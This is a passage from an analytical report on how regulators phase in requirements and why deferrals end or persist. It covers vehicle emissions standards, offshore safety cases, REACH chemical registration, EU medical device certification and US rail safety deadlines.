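The EPA therefore predicted a car's later emissions by multiplying its emissions at 4,000 miles, after some adjustments, by a "deterioration factor". For Ford's cars the average hydrocarbon factor was 0.80, which implied they would get cleaner with age. The National Academy of Sciences had used 2.5. A car that emitted 0.30 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles would emit 0.24 at 50,000 miles using the EPA's factor and 0.75 using the Academy's. The limit was 0.41, so the choice of factor could determine whether the technology counted as available.

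Four makers appealed, and in February 1973 the court told the EPA to reconsider. The court agreed that makers had to show they could not comply, but they had submitted all the available test results, and most were failures. To outweigh those results with a prediction, the EPA had to show that its method was reliable.

The court also reasoned that suspending the standards needlessly would do little damage, because 1974 cars already had to emit 80 per cent less hydrocarbons and 69 per cent less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled cars. But wrongly refusing a suspension could halt production in an industry that supported about one job in seven. It might even increase pollution, if drivers disliked the new cars and kept their old ones.

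George Allen, an EPA official, had argued at the hearings that if the EPA wrongly refused a suspension, it could relax the limit later, but that it probably could not withdraw a suspension carmakers had relied on. The court replied that a late relaxation would hurt whichever company had prepared best. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors on catalysts, so relaxing the limit at the last minute to suit General Motors would leave Ford with costlier cars that drove worse.

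The court was right about Ford, but it also thought the EPA's power to shut down the industry "would undoubtedly never be exercised". Carmakers presumably thought so too, which is the problem Kydland and Prescott described.

The court answered that a limited "safety valve" makes it easier to hold firm on everything else. It stressed that its view of a one-year suspension did not support further suspensions, and that the 1976 date was absolute.

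### A compulsory first step in California

Ruckelshaus issued a new decision on 11 April 1973, reprinted in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973). The most promising device was the catalytic converter, which burns off pollutants in the exhaust system. He required it on 1975 cars only in California, which bought about a tenth of the country's new cars, instead of requiring it nationwide or giving the industry another year without it.

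| Limit, in grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | NOx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical car without controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| National limit, 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| National interim limit, 1975 | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| California limit, 1975 | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Original limit for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

By then the technology looked much better. Six General Motors cars had completed 50,000 miles, and three of them still met the original limits. Ruckelshaus thought that models making up 66 per cent of sales would almost certainly pass. He worried mainly about production, because makers would need about ten million converters in the first year and had almost no experience of making them. He took this warning seriously partly because some converter suppliers repeated it, even though a delay would reduce their sales.

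### Did the deadline still force the catalytic converter?

The 1976 date proved less firm than the court had hoped. Congress postponed the limits in 1974. Automakers then requested another one-year suspension, covering 1977 models (article reprinted in the Congressional Record, 1975), and the EPA granted it. In 1975, President Ford asked Congress to keep the existing limits through the 1981 model year, in a message held by the Ford Library. A filibuster killed a set of amendments in 1976, according to *Auto Emissions Fact Sheet* (Muskie, 1977), and Congress settled the dates in 1977.

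| Pollutant | Original limit (grams per mile) | Original model year | After the 1974 and 1975 delays | After the 1977 amendments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1978 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1978 | 1981, with waivers possible |
| NOx | 0.4 | 1976 | 1978 | 1981, at 1.0 |

Catalytic converters nevertheless came into use on time. *Milestones In Auto Emissions Control*, an EPA history, dates the first converters and the unleaded petrol they needed to 1975. Most new American cars had a converter that year, although the EPA had expected carmakers to meet the interim limits outside California largely without them.

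Carmakers also adopted the converter because it let engineers tune the engine for fuel economy and clean up the exhaust afterwards, which became more attractive when oil prices rose in late 1973. But in April, before prices rose, Ruckelshaus had found that carmakers were already building factories and ordering tools to fit converters to every 1975 car. The deadline therefore probably did force them to adopt the converter, because the EPA refused to suspend the limit until they had made most of the investment.

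NOx is a weaker example. Automakers had less success reducing it, and Congress more than doubled the limit. The original 0.4-gram limit returned only with the next federal standards, which began in 1994.

### How Tier 2 combined a schedule with an average

The 1970 Act applied one limit to every new car in a given year. EPA's *Control of Air Pollution From New Motor Vehicles* (2000), the rule known as Tier 2, instead applied a new limit to a growing share of each maker's sales. EPA published the rule four years before the first step took effect.

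Under the schedule in EPA (2004), 25 per cent of a maker's cars and light trucks had to meet the new standard in 2004, 50 per cent in 2005, 75 per cent in 2006 and all of them in 2007. These vehicles could emit an average of 0.07 grams of NOx per mile. The others had to meet interim limits, which for cars meant an average of 0.30 grams. A company that sells 100,000 cars a year would face this schedule:

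| Model year | Cars under the new standard | Cars under the interim limit | Highest permitted average for all cars (grams per mile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 25,000 | 75,000 | 0.243 |
| 2005 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 0.185 |
| 2006 | 75,000 | 25,000 | 0.128 |
| 2007 | 100,000 | 0 | 0.070 |

The company could convert its easiest models first and learn from them. DieselNet's *USA*, a guide to the standards, explains that makers could also certify a vehicle to any of Tier 2's eight permanent and three temporary "bins", each with its own limits, as long as their fleet met the average.

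Credits let a company use a surplus from one year to cover a shortfall in another. Suppose that in 2005 the company puts 30,000 cars in a bin with a limit of 0.04 grams and 20,000 in one with a limit of 0.10. Their average is 0.064, which is 0.006 below the standard. Multiplying that by 50,000 cars gives the company 300 credits. In 2006 it has 35,000 cars at 0.04 and 40,000 at 0.10, for an average of 0.072. That is 0.002 over the standard on 75,000 cars, so the company needs 150 credits. It can use half of its saved credits and keep the rest or sell them to a competitor.

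Credits partly solve the problem that worried the court in 1973, because a company that moves early has something to sell. It also has a reason to oppose any weakening of the standard, which would make its credits worth less. But saved credits allow higher emissions later, so a fleet can be dirtier than the nominal standard allows in the year the schedule is supposed to end.

Heavier trucks, including many large sport utility vehicles, had until 2009. DieselNet reports that before then they had to phase in an interim average of 0.20 grams, and that those still outside the phase-in each had a cap of 0.60 grams. Oil refiners had to cut the sulphur in petrol because sulphur damages converters, and some small refiners got weaker limits through 2007.

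### What happened when California removed the early steps

In 1990 the California Air Resources Board (CARB) set targets for cars with no exhaust emissions, which in practice meant battery-electric cars. According to CARB's *Final Statement of Reasons for Rulemaking*, these cars had to make up 2 per cent of each large maker's output for the state from 1998, 5 per cent from 2001 and 10 per cent from 2003.

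In March 1996, after a year of dispute with the car and oil industries, CARB dropped the first two steps and kept the third. The Los Angeles Times' *State Air Board Repeals Mandate for Electric Cars* (1996) reported that the cancelled quotas would have put 160,000 electric cars on sale through 2002. CARB replaced them with binding agreements, announced in *Consumer Driven Electric Vehicle Introduction Adopted by ARB*, for seven makers to put up to 3,750 cars with advanced batteries on the road. The makers also agreed to sell a cleaner petrol car nationally from 2001.

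CARB had some reason to doubt that enough people would buy the electric cars of 1998, and the cleaner petrol cars may have reduced pollution more. But dropping the 2 per cent step left makers with a jump from a few thousand electric cars to a tenth of the market in a single year. That step would have given makers and their battery suppliers experience, as the California converter requirement did in 1975, and shown CARB whether 10 per cent was realistic.

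The last step, set for 2003, did not take effect as planned either. *2003 Zero Emission Vehicle Program Changes* (2004) recounts that in 1998 CARB gave partial credit to very clean petrol cars. WardsAuto's *California eases electric vehicle mandate, but not enough for automakers* (2001) reported that CARB had halved the 2003 requirement for electric cars to 2 per cent of sales. The resulting rule required between 4,450 and 15,450 vehicles, according to CARB's *California Light-Duty Motor Vehicle Emission Control Timeline* (2026). CARB's history of the programme records that a lawsuit filed in January 2002 led a federal judge to block enforcement of the revised rule. The board then had to redesign it again.

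### Buying trucks before the standard changes

Economists have tried to measure the early buying of diesel trucks that a new standard can cause.

Lam and Bausell (2007) studied the effect of the EPA's decision to bring forward its 2004 diesel standards. Using US and Canadian production data from 1992 to 2003, they found that heavy truck output rose by 20 to 23 per cent in the six months before the new compliance date. They thought buyers might have been avoiding the more expensive engines, but could not rule out that buyers had other worries about the change.

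The next standard took effect in 2007. *Anticipation and environmental regulation* (Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins, 2018) found a spike in truck sales just beforehand and a slump of the same size afterwards, which suggests that buyers mostly moved their purchases forward rather than buying more trucks. *2007 Truck Market* (Smith and Lockridge, 2007) reports that industry analysts put early purchases at around 55,000, and that dealers had also stocked up on trucks with the older engines.

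A later study by the consultancy ERM (2022) disagreed. It compared heavy trucks with cars and light trucks and found no effect on truck-manufacturing employment around the standards of 2004, 2007, 2010 and 2014. ERM also claimed more broadly that there was no evidence of early buying, which Kenny Vieth, an analyst at the forecasting firm ACT Research, called "nonsense" in Heavy Duty Trucking's *Environmental Group Says ‘No Evidence’ of Truck Prebuys* (2022). The employment result is compatible with early buying, since a factory can meet a few busy months with overtime. Early buying therefore seems real for at least the 2004 and 2007 standards, though the evidence is weaker for 2010 and 2014.

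### Europe keeps the limit and changes the test

The European Union lowered its NOx limit for diesel cars from 500 milligrams per kilometre in 2000 to 80 in 2014, when the Euro 6 standard began to apply. Emissions on the road fell much less. Cars had to pass only a laboratory test, in which they followed a fixed 20-minute pattern of gentle driving on rollers. When the International Council on Clean Transportation tested 15 modern diesels on roads in 2014, they emitted about seven times the Euro 6 limit on average. A year later, Volkswagen admitted that it had programmed cars to recognise the laboratory test.

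The EU responded by adding a road test. A technician attaches portable measuring equipment to the exhaust and drives for 90 to 120 minutes through towns and on country roads and motorways. The maker cannot know in advance exactly what traffic, hills or weather the car will meet. The limit of 80 milligrams stayed the same, but makers now had to provide much stronger proof that their cars met it.

The European Commission phased in this demand for evidence. From 2016, manufacturers had to measure and report emissions on the road but did not have to meet a limit on them. Road emissions then had to stay within the laboratory limit multiplied by a "conformity factor", which allowed for measurement error and, at first, gave manufacturers time to adapt.

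| Conformity factor | Permitted NOx on the road (mg/km) | New models | All new cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 168 | September 2017 | September 2019 |
| 1.43 (originally 1.5) | 114 | January 2020 | January 2021 |
| 1.1 | 88 | September 2023 | September 2024 |

BusinessGreen's *EU ordered to strengthen car emissions tests in 'landmark' court ruling* described the allowance as a loophole that followed industry lobbying. The allowance was generous, but the road limit of 168 milligrams was still much stricter in practice than the laboratory limit of 80. A typical car in the 2014 road tests emitted about 560 milligrams, so even the first step required a cut of 70 per cent.

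The allowance also shrank over time. The Commission had tied part of it to the accuracy of the portable equipment and promised to review that part every year. Outsiders could check that the reason for the allowance weakened as the equipment improved.

Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the first allowance in court and won on 13 December 2018, according to the General Court of the European Union's *The General Court upholds the actions brought by the cities of Paris* (2018). The court held that the Commission had no power to use a testing rule to change the 80-milligram limit, which the Parliament and member states had set in legislation. DieselNet's *EU court rejects “excessively high” RDE NOx limits* (2018) explains that the decision annulled the provisions setting the 168-milligram limit. The Commission had 12 months to amend them, according to ClientEarth's *Cities as the new environmental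 watchdog in the EU*.

The cities could sue only if the rule affected them directly. The General Court thought it did, because the cities could no longer ban cars that met the relaxed limit. Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed, and on 13 January 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that the cities had kept their power to restrict traffic and so had no right to bring the case. It set aside the 2018 judgment without deciding whether the Commission had exceeded its powers. The allowance therefore remained lawful, and the Commission later cut it to 10 per cent.

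### Where the standards stand in late 2026

The United States still limits NOx and other local pollutants from vehicles but has abolished its limits on their greenhouse gas emissions. The EPA's last greenhouse gas schedule, adopted in 2024, was to tighten each year from the 2027 model year to 2032. The EPA repealed it on 12 February 2026, as the first step was beginning, along with every earlier greenhouse gas standard back to the 2012 model year. The repeal also removed the credit system, including its banking and trading provisions, according to Mondaq's *EPA Rescinds Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026).

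The EPA withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, which was the legal basis for the standards, and concluded that the Clean Air Act had never authorised them. It did not argue that makers needed more time. National Law Review's *In a Significant Step Towards Deregulation, EPA Repeals 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026) reports that the EPA also argued that eliminating all vehicle emissions would make no material difference to the climate by 2100. A schedule set by an agency is vulnerable to this kind of change, however carefully the agency designs its steps. In the 1970s, Congress had written the emission limits into the statute, so the EPA could suspend them for a year but could not repeal them.

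The repeal took effect on 20 April (Jones, *GHG Emission Standards Face Clean Air Act Tests*, 2026). Seventeen health and environmental organisations had already sued, and 24 states joined a second challenge in March (Mondaq, *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*, 2026). The states' case was still pending on 19 November (Jones, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*, 2026).

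Separate fuel-economy standards remain, but in July 2025 Congress reduced the fine for missing them to zero. California's power to set its own limits is in dispute. Congress cancelled federal approval of the state's latest electric-car targets in 2025, and the federal government sued CARB in June 2026. In September a judge temporarily stopped the EPA from making an older exemption for California depend on congressional approval, according to *Court Stalls EPA Plan to Override California’s Vehicle Pollution Standards* (Beamer, 2026).

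The EU has kept its limits on carbon dioxide but made the 2025 step easier to meet. From 2025, average emissions from new cars had to be 15 per cent below their 2021 level, and a carmaker that missed its target would owe €95 for each excess gram per kilometre on every car sold. In June 2025 the EU let carmakers comply on average over 2025 to 2027 instead of every year. Suppose a carmaker has a target of 94 grams and sells the same number of cars each year. If it averages 100 grams in 2025 and 96 in 2026, it must average 86 in 2027 to avoid a fine.

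The three-year average formally requires the same total reduction, but it lets companies leave the hardest part until 2027, when several could be far behind at once and ask for more relief. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed replacing the 100 per cent cut due in 2035 with a 90 per cent cut, and allowing another three-year average from 2030.

For local pollutants, the EU is again changing how carmakers must prove compliance more than the limits themselves. The Euro 7 standard, adopted in 2024, keeps the Euro 6 exhaust limits but requires cars to meet them for longer, up to 200,000 kilometres or ten years, with a small allowance for age. It also adds the first limits on particles from brakes. The standard applies to new car models from 29 November 2026 and to all new cars a year later.

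## What happens when a law demands evidence in stages?

A firm can file a safety document on time without showing that its system is safe. A law that requires evidence therefore needs two deadlines, one by which the firm must file the document and one by which an assessor must have accepted it.

In the 1990s Britain set dates for both filing and approving safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations, and it kept to them. The EU's chemicals law, REACH, set dates only for filing, and the EU's chemicals agency later found important gaps in most of the files it checked. The EU's medical devices law required manufacturers to have an assessor's approval by a fixed date, but there were too few assessors, and lawmakers postponed the date.

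### Two deadlines for offshore installations

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, and killed 167 people. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety* (1994), one crew had removed a safety valve from a pump, and the next crew did not know it was missing because the platform's work permit system had failed. When a similar pump stopped, they tried to start the one without the valve.

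Government inspectors had visited Piper Alpha regularly, and its operator had been convicted over faults they found. But Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that the inspection system did too little to examine how the company managed safety. The government accepted his recommendations on 12 November 1990, the day it published his report (Hansard, 1990). Each installation would need a safety case. New installations could not start work until the regulator had accepted theirs, while operators of existing ones were to submit cases "as urgently as practicable".

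Ministers gave that phrase specific dates in *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1992), which mostly took effect on 31 May 1993. Operators of existing installations had until 30 November 1993 to file a safety case. After that date, an installation could legally keep operating only if its operator had filed, and after 30 November 1995 only if the case had been accepted.

Tony Barrell, who ran the new offshore division of Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), said the two-year gap was "not meant to allow for late submissions", as Oil & Gas Journal's *Deadlines Set for New U.K. Offshore Safety Rules* (1992) reported. HSE needed the time to read the cases and agree improvements with operators. If an operator filed late and HSE could not finish by the second date, the installation would have to stop production. By contrast, small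 American companies that put off preparing for an audit of their controls had been rewarded with another extension.

Onshore chemical plants already sent HSE safety reports, but these only had to contain certain information. Barrell (1992), in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*, argued that offshore operators had to demonstrate that their arrangements were adequate, and that it would be inconsistent to require this without deciding whether they had succeeded.

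### Hiring the assessors before the cases arrived

HSE took over offshore safety in April 1991, more than two years before the filing deadline. Its offshore division grew from about 100 staff to 226 in the first year, including 108 inspectors, and Barrell aimed for about 400 by April 1994. The government promised to raise its funding from £13 million in 1990/91 to £35 million in 1994/95.

Inspectors had been hard to find under the old system. In 1990 the energy secretary told Parliament that he faced stiff competition for people with the right skills, even after raising pay by 23 per cent. An opposition spokesman claimed that only eight full-time field inspectors had covered 217 installations at the time of the disaster.

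Operators also got some practice, as six projects volunteered for trial safety cases. The oil company Amerada Hess submitted its trial case in January 1992, ten months before ministers signed the regulations. Shell volunteered one of its most complex platforms, reasoning that it could serve as a model for the rest. Shell had 29 cases to write, each 300 to 400 pages long and costing £1 million to £1.5 million.

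Most operators nevertheless filed near the deadline. *Experiences of U.K. safety changes* (Knott, 1993) reported that HSE had received fewer than a quarter of the cases with ten weeks left. But 214 of the 215 cases it expected arrived on time, and the last was delayed on its way from Norway, according to a minister's answer in Hansard's *Offshore safety*.

HSE screened each case for missing information before specialists assessed it in detail. Hudson, an HSE official writing a year into the regime, explains in *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators* that HSE chose 64 cases to assess first. This gave every company early comments on at least one case, so it could correct its others before HSE read them closely.

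The assessors were learning too. At first they examined cases in too much detail, duplicated some of each other's work, and sent so many formal queries that operators became confused. HSE then told them to raise problems informally first and write only about those that remained unresolved.

### What the assessors found offshore

Many early safety cases had the right sections but did not connect them. Different teams and consultants had often written the parts, so a case might list hazards, calculate risks and promise improvements without showing that the improvements followed from the calculations. Some operators took the requirement for "suitable and sufficient" numerical risk assessment to mean that they didn't need to do any. Others found that the risk to the crew's refuge was too high and tried to justify that risk by providing breathing apparatus.

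HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) counted 588 notes about problems that would or might prevent acceptance of a safety case. Operators had resolved 545 of them by the end of March 1995. In a limited sample of cases, about 10 per cent of notes led to tangible safety improvements, and the rest led only to clarifications or extra information. The larger changes cost between about £10,000 and £8 million. One operator replaced six mooring lines on a floating platform, and the owner of a drilling rig withdrew its case and stopped offering the rig in Britain.

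The 10 per cent figure could mean that the review mostly improved paperwork. HSE replied that operators made many changes before filing their cases because they knew HSE would read them closely. HSE had an interest in saying so and could not measure the effect, but Shell's experience supports the claim. The company reported spending an average of about £20 million per installation on work it had identified while preparing its cases.

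By the end of March 1995, HSE had accepted 89 of the 216 cases and was behind its plan. Eight months later, it had accepted all 225 cases for existing installations and refused none, according to *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* (Baily, 1996). It therefore accepted 136 cases in those eight months, compared with 89 in the previous 22.

Experience explains part of the acceleration, and many cases had been waiting for answers on only one or two points. But Baily, who worked on the assessments at HSE, also says that operators did not have time to finish all the necessary improvements. The deadline was met partly because HSE accepted many cases based on a programme of future work, which sometimes included redoing the analysis as well as changing equipment.

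Evidence on whether the regime made people safer is encouraging but weak. HSE estimated from 13 cases with enough data that planned work would cut expected deaths on those installations by about 70 per cent, from 4 a year to 1.19. Three old platforms accounted for 82 per cent of the reduction. The figures relied on operators' own calculations and on the assumption that they would complete the work, some of which was for commercial reasons. Baily later said the 70 per cent reduction was achieved "through the safety case regime", which is more than the study claimed.

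Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, studied leaks of oil and gas, which can cause fires and explosions. They found a significant decline from 1995 to 2011 after controlling for factors including the age, type and location of installations. This is what one would expect if the safety cases worked, but better technology could also have reduced leaks. The data also begin after operators had filed their cases, so the study has no earlier period for comparison.

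A 1996 amendment required an independent and competent person to verify the parts of an installation most critical to its safety, according to HSE's *An evaluation of current legislative requirements for verification*. New regulations replaced the 1992 ones in April 2006 but kept the requirement to submit a case to HSE for acceptance.

### Chemicals that firms could sell once they had filed

REACH took effect in June 2007. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a chemical a year must register it by sending a dossier on the chemical's hazards to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). For chemicals already on the market, the law set three registration deadlines based on volume.

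| Tonnes a year, per company | Deadline | Examples of what the dossier must add |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | 30 November 2010 | Further studies of long-term effects and reproduction |
| 100 to 1,000 | 31 May 2013 | 90-day toxicity study, effects on unborn young |
| 10 to 100 | 31 May 2018 | 28-day toxicity study, chemical safety report |
| 1 to 10 | 31 May 2018 | Basic properties and, for many chemicals, simple toxicity tests |

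Each row also includes the requirements of the rows below it, so the companies that had to provide the most evidence had to file first. Known carcinogens and some other especially dangerous chemicals had the 2010 deadline even at lower volumes. The evidence required increased with a company's volume rather than over time. A firm that made 5 tonnes a year had to supply only the basic data in 2018, and would have to supply more only if its volume grew. For some of the most demanding animal studies, a company proposed the test and waited for ECHA's permission, so even a complete dossier could lack the result.

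In the interim, a company that wanted to qualify for the later dates only had to pre-register during the second half of 2008, giving little more than its name, the chemical and the expected volume. EU officials had expected about 180,000 pre-registrations and received more than two million. Pre-registering was free, so companies probably did it for anything they might one day want to sell, and ECHA could learn little from the total about how many dossiers to expect.

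The filing deadlines held, and companies submitted about 25,000 dossiers for the first, 9,000 for the second and 33,000 for the third. But Article 20 of REACH limits ECHA's initial check to whether a dossier is complete and expressly excludes the quality of the data, so ECHA can reject a dossier for a missing section but not for a poor study. Software did most of this checking until 2016, when ECHA staff also began checking for dossiers that gave no real reason for omitting a test.

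ECHA checked the quality of dossiers only afterwards, in what the law calls compliance checks, and originally had to check just 5 per cent of dossiers in each volume band. It found important information missing from roughly two-thirds of those it checked. That share may overstate the problem across all dossiers, because ECHA increasingly picked dossiers it already suspected were deficient.

A German government institute avoided this problem by screening more than 1,800 dossiers for chemicals in the highest volume band. It reported in 2015 that 58 per cent clearly failed at least one requirement. The true failure rate could have been higher, because nearly all the other dossiers contained something too complex to judge by screening, often an argument that tests on a similar chemical made a new test unnecessary.

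A company had little financial reason to submit a complete dossier. Suppose a required study costs €100,000 and ECHA has a one-in-twenty chance of checking the dossier. If ECHA finds the study missing, it orders the study, and the company can usually keep selling while it complies. Leaving the study out then costs the company €5,000 on average. A fine or a suspension of sales would raise that cost, but enforcement was up to national authorities.

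In 2020 the EU raised the minimum share of dossiers that ECHA must check from 5 to 20 per cent, with deadlines of 2023 for volumes of at least 100 tonnes and 2027 for smaller ones. In the example, this raises the average cost of omitting the study to €20,000, which is still far below the cost of doing it. A reform that the Commission discussed with member states in 2025 would matter more, because registrations would expire after ten years and ECHA could revoke the registrations of companies that did not fix their dossiers.

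The weak dossiers were still better than nothing, because ECHA publishes much of their content and many older chemicals had very little public safety data before. Filing also gave ECHA a list of which companies made which chemicals, so it could at least see where the gaps were.

### Medical devices and the shortage of assessors

Before a company can sell most medical devices in the EU, from contact lenses to pacemakers, it needs a certificate from a *notified body*, an organisation, usually private, that national authorities have approved to assess devices. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that the company PIP had been filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone, although a notified body had certified its quality system.

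The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in April 2017, required stronger clinical evidence for many devices. It also made every notified body apply for approval again under stricter rules. The regulation was due to apply from May 2020, but the EU delayed it to May 2021 because of the pandemic. Devices with certificates under the old law could stay on sale until May 2024 at the latest, if their manufacturers did not change them significantly. In the meantime, manufacturers had to follow the new rules on monitoring devices in use and reporting accidents.

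The stricter approval process reduced the supply of assessors just as demand for them rose. In January 2023, when the Commission proposed an extension, there were 36 approved notified bodies. By October 2022, they had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates. Manufacturers held about 22,800 certificates under the old law, roughly 17,000 of which were due to expire in the first five months of 2024.

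Notified bodies expected to have issued about 7,000 new certificates by May 2024 if nothing changed. At that rate, about 260 a month, replacing all the old certificates would have taken until 2029. This estimate is rough because some manufacturers planned to drop products or combine certificates. Manufacturers caused part of the delay by applying late or sending incomplete files.

If the EU had kept the 2024 date, hospitals could have lost devices whose makers had applied in good time. Lawmakers agreed to the extension in under three months, as Regulation 2023/607. Most implants and other high-risk devices now have until 31 December 2027, and medium- and lower-risk devices have until 31 December 2028. Manufacturers get the extra time only if they meet several conditions:

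- By 26 May 2024 they had to have a quality management system that met the new law and apply to a notified body.
- By 26 September 2024 they had to have a signed agreement with that body.
- The device must still meet the old law, without significant changes to its design or purpose, and must not pose an unacceptable risk.

A manufacturer of hip implants therefore lost the extension unless it had applied by May 2024, in which case it could wait in the queue until the end of 2027. Six years after passing the law, the EU had in effect adopted the British arrangement of separate dates for filing and acceptance. But the new filing date was weaker than the British one because a manufacturer could agree with its notified body to send the full technical file for some devices later, so the queue could form again in 2027 and 2028.

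The EU has also postponed a parallel law on diagnostic tests twice, in 2022 and 2024. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a wider reform of both laws that would replace the five-year limit on certificates with periodic reviews, so that assessors could spend less time on renewals. But when a certificate expires, the manufacturer has to satisfy the assessor to stay on the market, whereas after a review the product would stay on the market unless the assessor acted.

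### How the three regimes compare

| | Offshore safety cases | REACH registration | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim duty | File a full safety case by November 1993 | Pre-register in 2008 | Monitor devices in use from 2021, apply for a certificate by May 2024 |
| Assessor capacity | 226 staff by April 1992 for about 216 cases | One agency for tens of thousands of dossiers | 36 notified bodies in January 2023 for about 22,800 old certificates |
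| Right to refuse | Yes, on quality | Only if the dossier was incomplete | Yes, on quality |
| Quality check after filing | Every case, before acceptance | A sample, after registration | Every application, though the depth varies with risk |

The number of filings probably explains much of the difference. HSE had one inspector for every two cases even in April 1992, although inspectors had other work too. To read 25,000 dossiers with the same care, ECHA would have needed either far more assessors or far fewer chemicals in the first group. A law covering a handful of frontier AI developers would be closer to the offshore rules in this respect.

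The number of assessors also depends on who has to hire them. The British government paid for inspectors in advance, knowing roughly how many installations there were. A notified body earns fees only when manufacturers apply, so it has less reason to hire early. Manufacturers also have less reason to apply early if they expect the deadline to move. The 2023 conditions addressed this delay in applications by making the application date binding, but they included no funding for assessors.

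A right to refuse is useful only if the assessor can accept the consequences of using it. HSE could threaten one operator with closure without stopping North Sea production. Closing a hundred installations on the same day in November 1995 would have been much harder, and HSE avoided that choice by accepting promises of later work. The EU could not avoid the choice in 2023, because thousands of devices had not received a decision.

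Accepting promises is a reasonable compromise if someone checks that firms keep them. Baily reports that HSE inspectors were checking for this in 1996, while some operators, under pressure to cut costs, were already reconsidering measures in their safety cases and proposing alternatives. Inspectors also had to check whether the cases were true. On one installation with an accepted case, the operator had used the original drawings to show that the force of an explosion could escape safely. Hudson reports that inspectors found new equipment there that was not on the drawings, which cast doubt on the case's conclusions about risk.

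## Why do some deferrals end while others last?

Deferrals seem somewhat more likely to end when extending them takes a new law, and when firms have to build part of the full requirement while they wait. Neither condition guarantees that a deferral will end. Five more cases, mostly American, help separate these conditions from others that seem just as plausible. Two deferrals ended, one exemption shrank almost to nothing, and two exemptions have lasted 20 years or more.

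### A railroad deadline that Congress moved once

Positive train control equipment automatically slows or stops a train if the driver passes a stop signal or goes too fast. Congress required it on many main lines in October 2008, a month after a collision near Los Angeles killed 25 people, and gave railroads until the end of 2015. GAO's *Positive Train Control*, published in September 2015, found that 20 of the 29 railroads it reviewed expected to finish one to five years late. According to a hearing of the U.S. Senate (2018), Congress postponed the deadline two months before it arrived, amid reports that no railroad could meet it.

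Extensions of the audit rule for small American companies rewarded firms for being unready. Congress also gave unready railroads more time, but it attached conditions, which the U.S. Code's *Implementation of positive train control systems* (2018) sets out. The new deadline was the end of 2018. A railroad could get up to 24 months more only if by then it had installed all its equipment, acquired the radio spectrum it needed, trained its staff and started running trains under the system on part of its network. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) had to approve the extra time for any railroad that met the conditions, but could not approve a date after 2020.

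Each railroad also had to set yearly targets for equipment and training, and report its progress every year. The government had to publish the reports within 60 days. The FRA could fine a railroad for missing its own targets, and in 2017 it began cases against seven railroads for missing targets and seven for reporting late, as Reyes (2018) told Congress in *Oversight of Positive Train Control Implementation in the United States*.

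Nearly all of the 42 railroads took the extension. GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2020) counted only four that had finished by the end of 2018, and no others finished in the last nine months of 2019. The railroads were competing for the same few suppliers, and then the pandemic stopped many of the suppliers' staff from travelling. The FRA listed eight railroads as at risk of missing the deadline. But the agency's head had publicly said he would recommend the maximum fine for any railroad that was late, and some of the railroads that GAO interviewed were planning to suspend trains or replace them with buses if necessary.

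On 29 December 2020, two days before the deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that the system was running on all 57,536 required miles. Some software was still unfinished, so the FRA let railroads use manual procedures where one company's track met another's until it was ready, much as Britain's offshore regulator accepted safety cases that included promises of later work. About $3.4 billion in government grants and loans also helped the railroads meet the deadline. The five-year delay prolonged the risk of accidents that the system could have prevented. By 2018, federal accident investigators had looked into 22 such accidents since the 2008 law.

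### How small refiners lost their lead allowance

Oil refiners used to add lead to petrol as a cheap way of making it suitable for powerful engines. Lead is poisonous, especially to small children, and the EPA began to limit it in the 1970s. From October 1980, large refiners were limited to an average of 0.5 grams of lead per gallon. Small refiners had looser limits until October 1982, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Small Refiner Lead Phase-down Task Force v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1983). The House of Representatives had voted to make their special treatment permanent, but Congress adopted the Senate's five-year grace period.

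The interim limits were looser for smaller refineries. The smallest could use 2.65 grams of lead per gallon, over five times the large refiners' limit, while one that made 25,000 barrels a day could use 0.80. A refinery qualified only if it had been running before October 1976, so nobody could build a small one to take advantage of the looser limits. Its owner's total capacity also could not exceed 137,500 barrels a day, which kept major oil companies from claiming the limits for their smaller plants.

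The EPA nearly dropped the end date anyway. In February 1982, during a push for deregulation under President Reagan, it proposed to suspend the date indefinitely. In August it proposed a looser limit for small refiners, with no end date. On 29 October it reversed itself and decided that small refiners would have to meet the same limit as everyone else from July 1983. It allowed the extra months because its own proposals had given small refiners some reason to delay their investments.

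Thirteen small refiners sued, and Texaco, Gulf, Sun and Exxon joined the case on the EPA's side. The court struck down the interim limit for the extra months, largely because the EPA had not given proper notice of it, but upheld the final limit. *Leading the Charge*, a history of the lead rules, explains that refiners who had already invested in making unleaded petrol cared more about equal treatment than about deregulation. The EPA also let refiners trade lead allowances, so a small refinery that could not afford new equipment could comply by buying allowances from a refiner that had already installed it.

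### An exemption that shrank with each application

Farmers used methyl bromide, a gas that damages the ozone layer, to kill pests in soil. The Montreal Protocol, the international treaty on such chemicals, required richer countries to stop producing and importing it by 2005, except for "critical uses". *A Bit of Good News for the Ozone Layer*, by the American environmental group NRDC, says governments expected these exceptions to be tiny.

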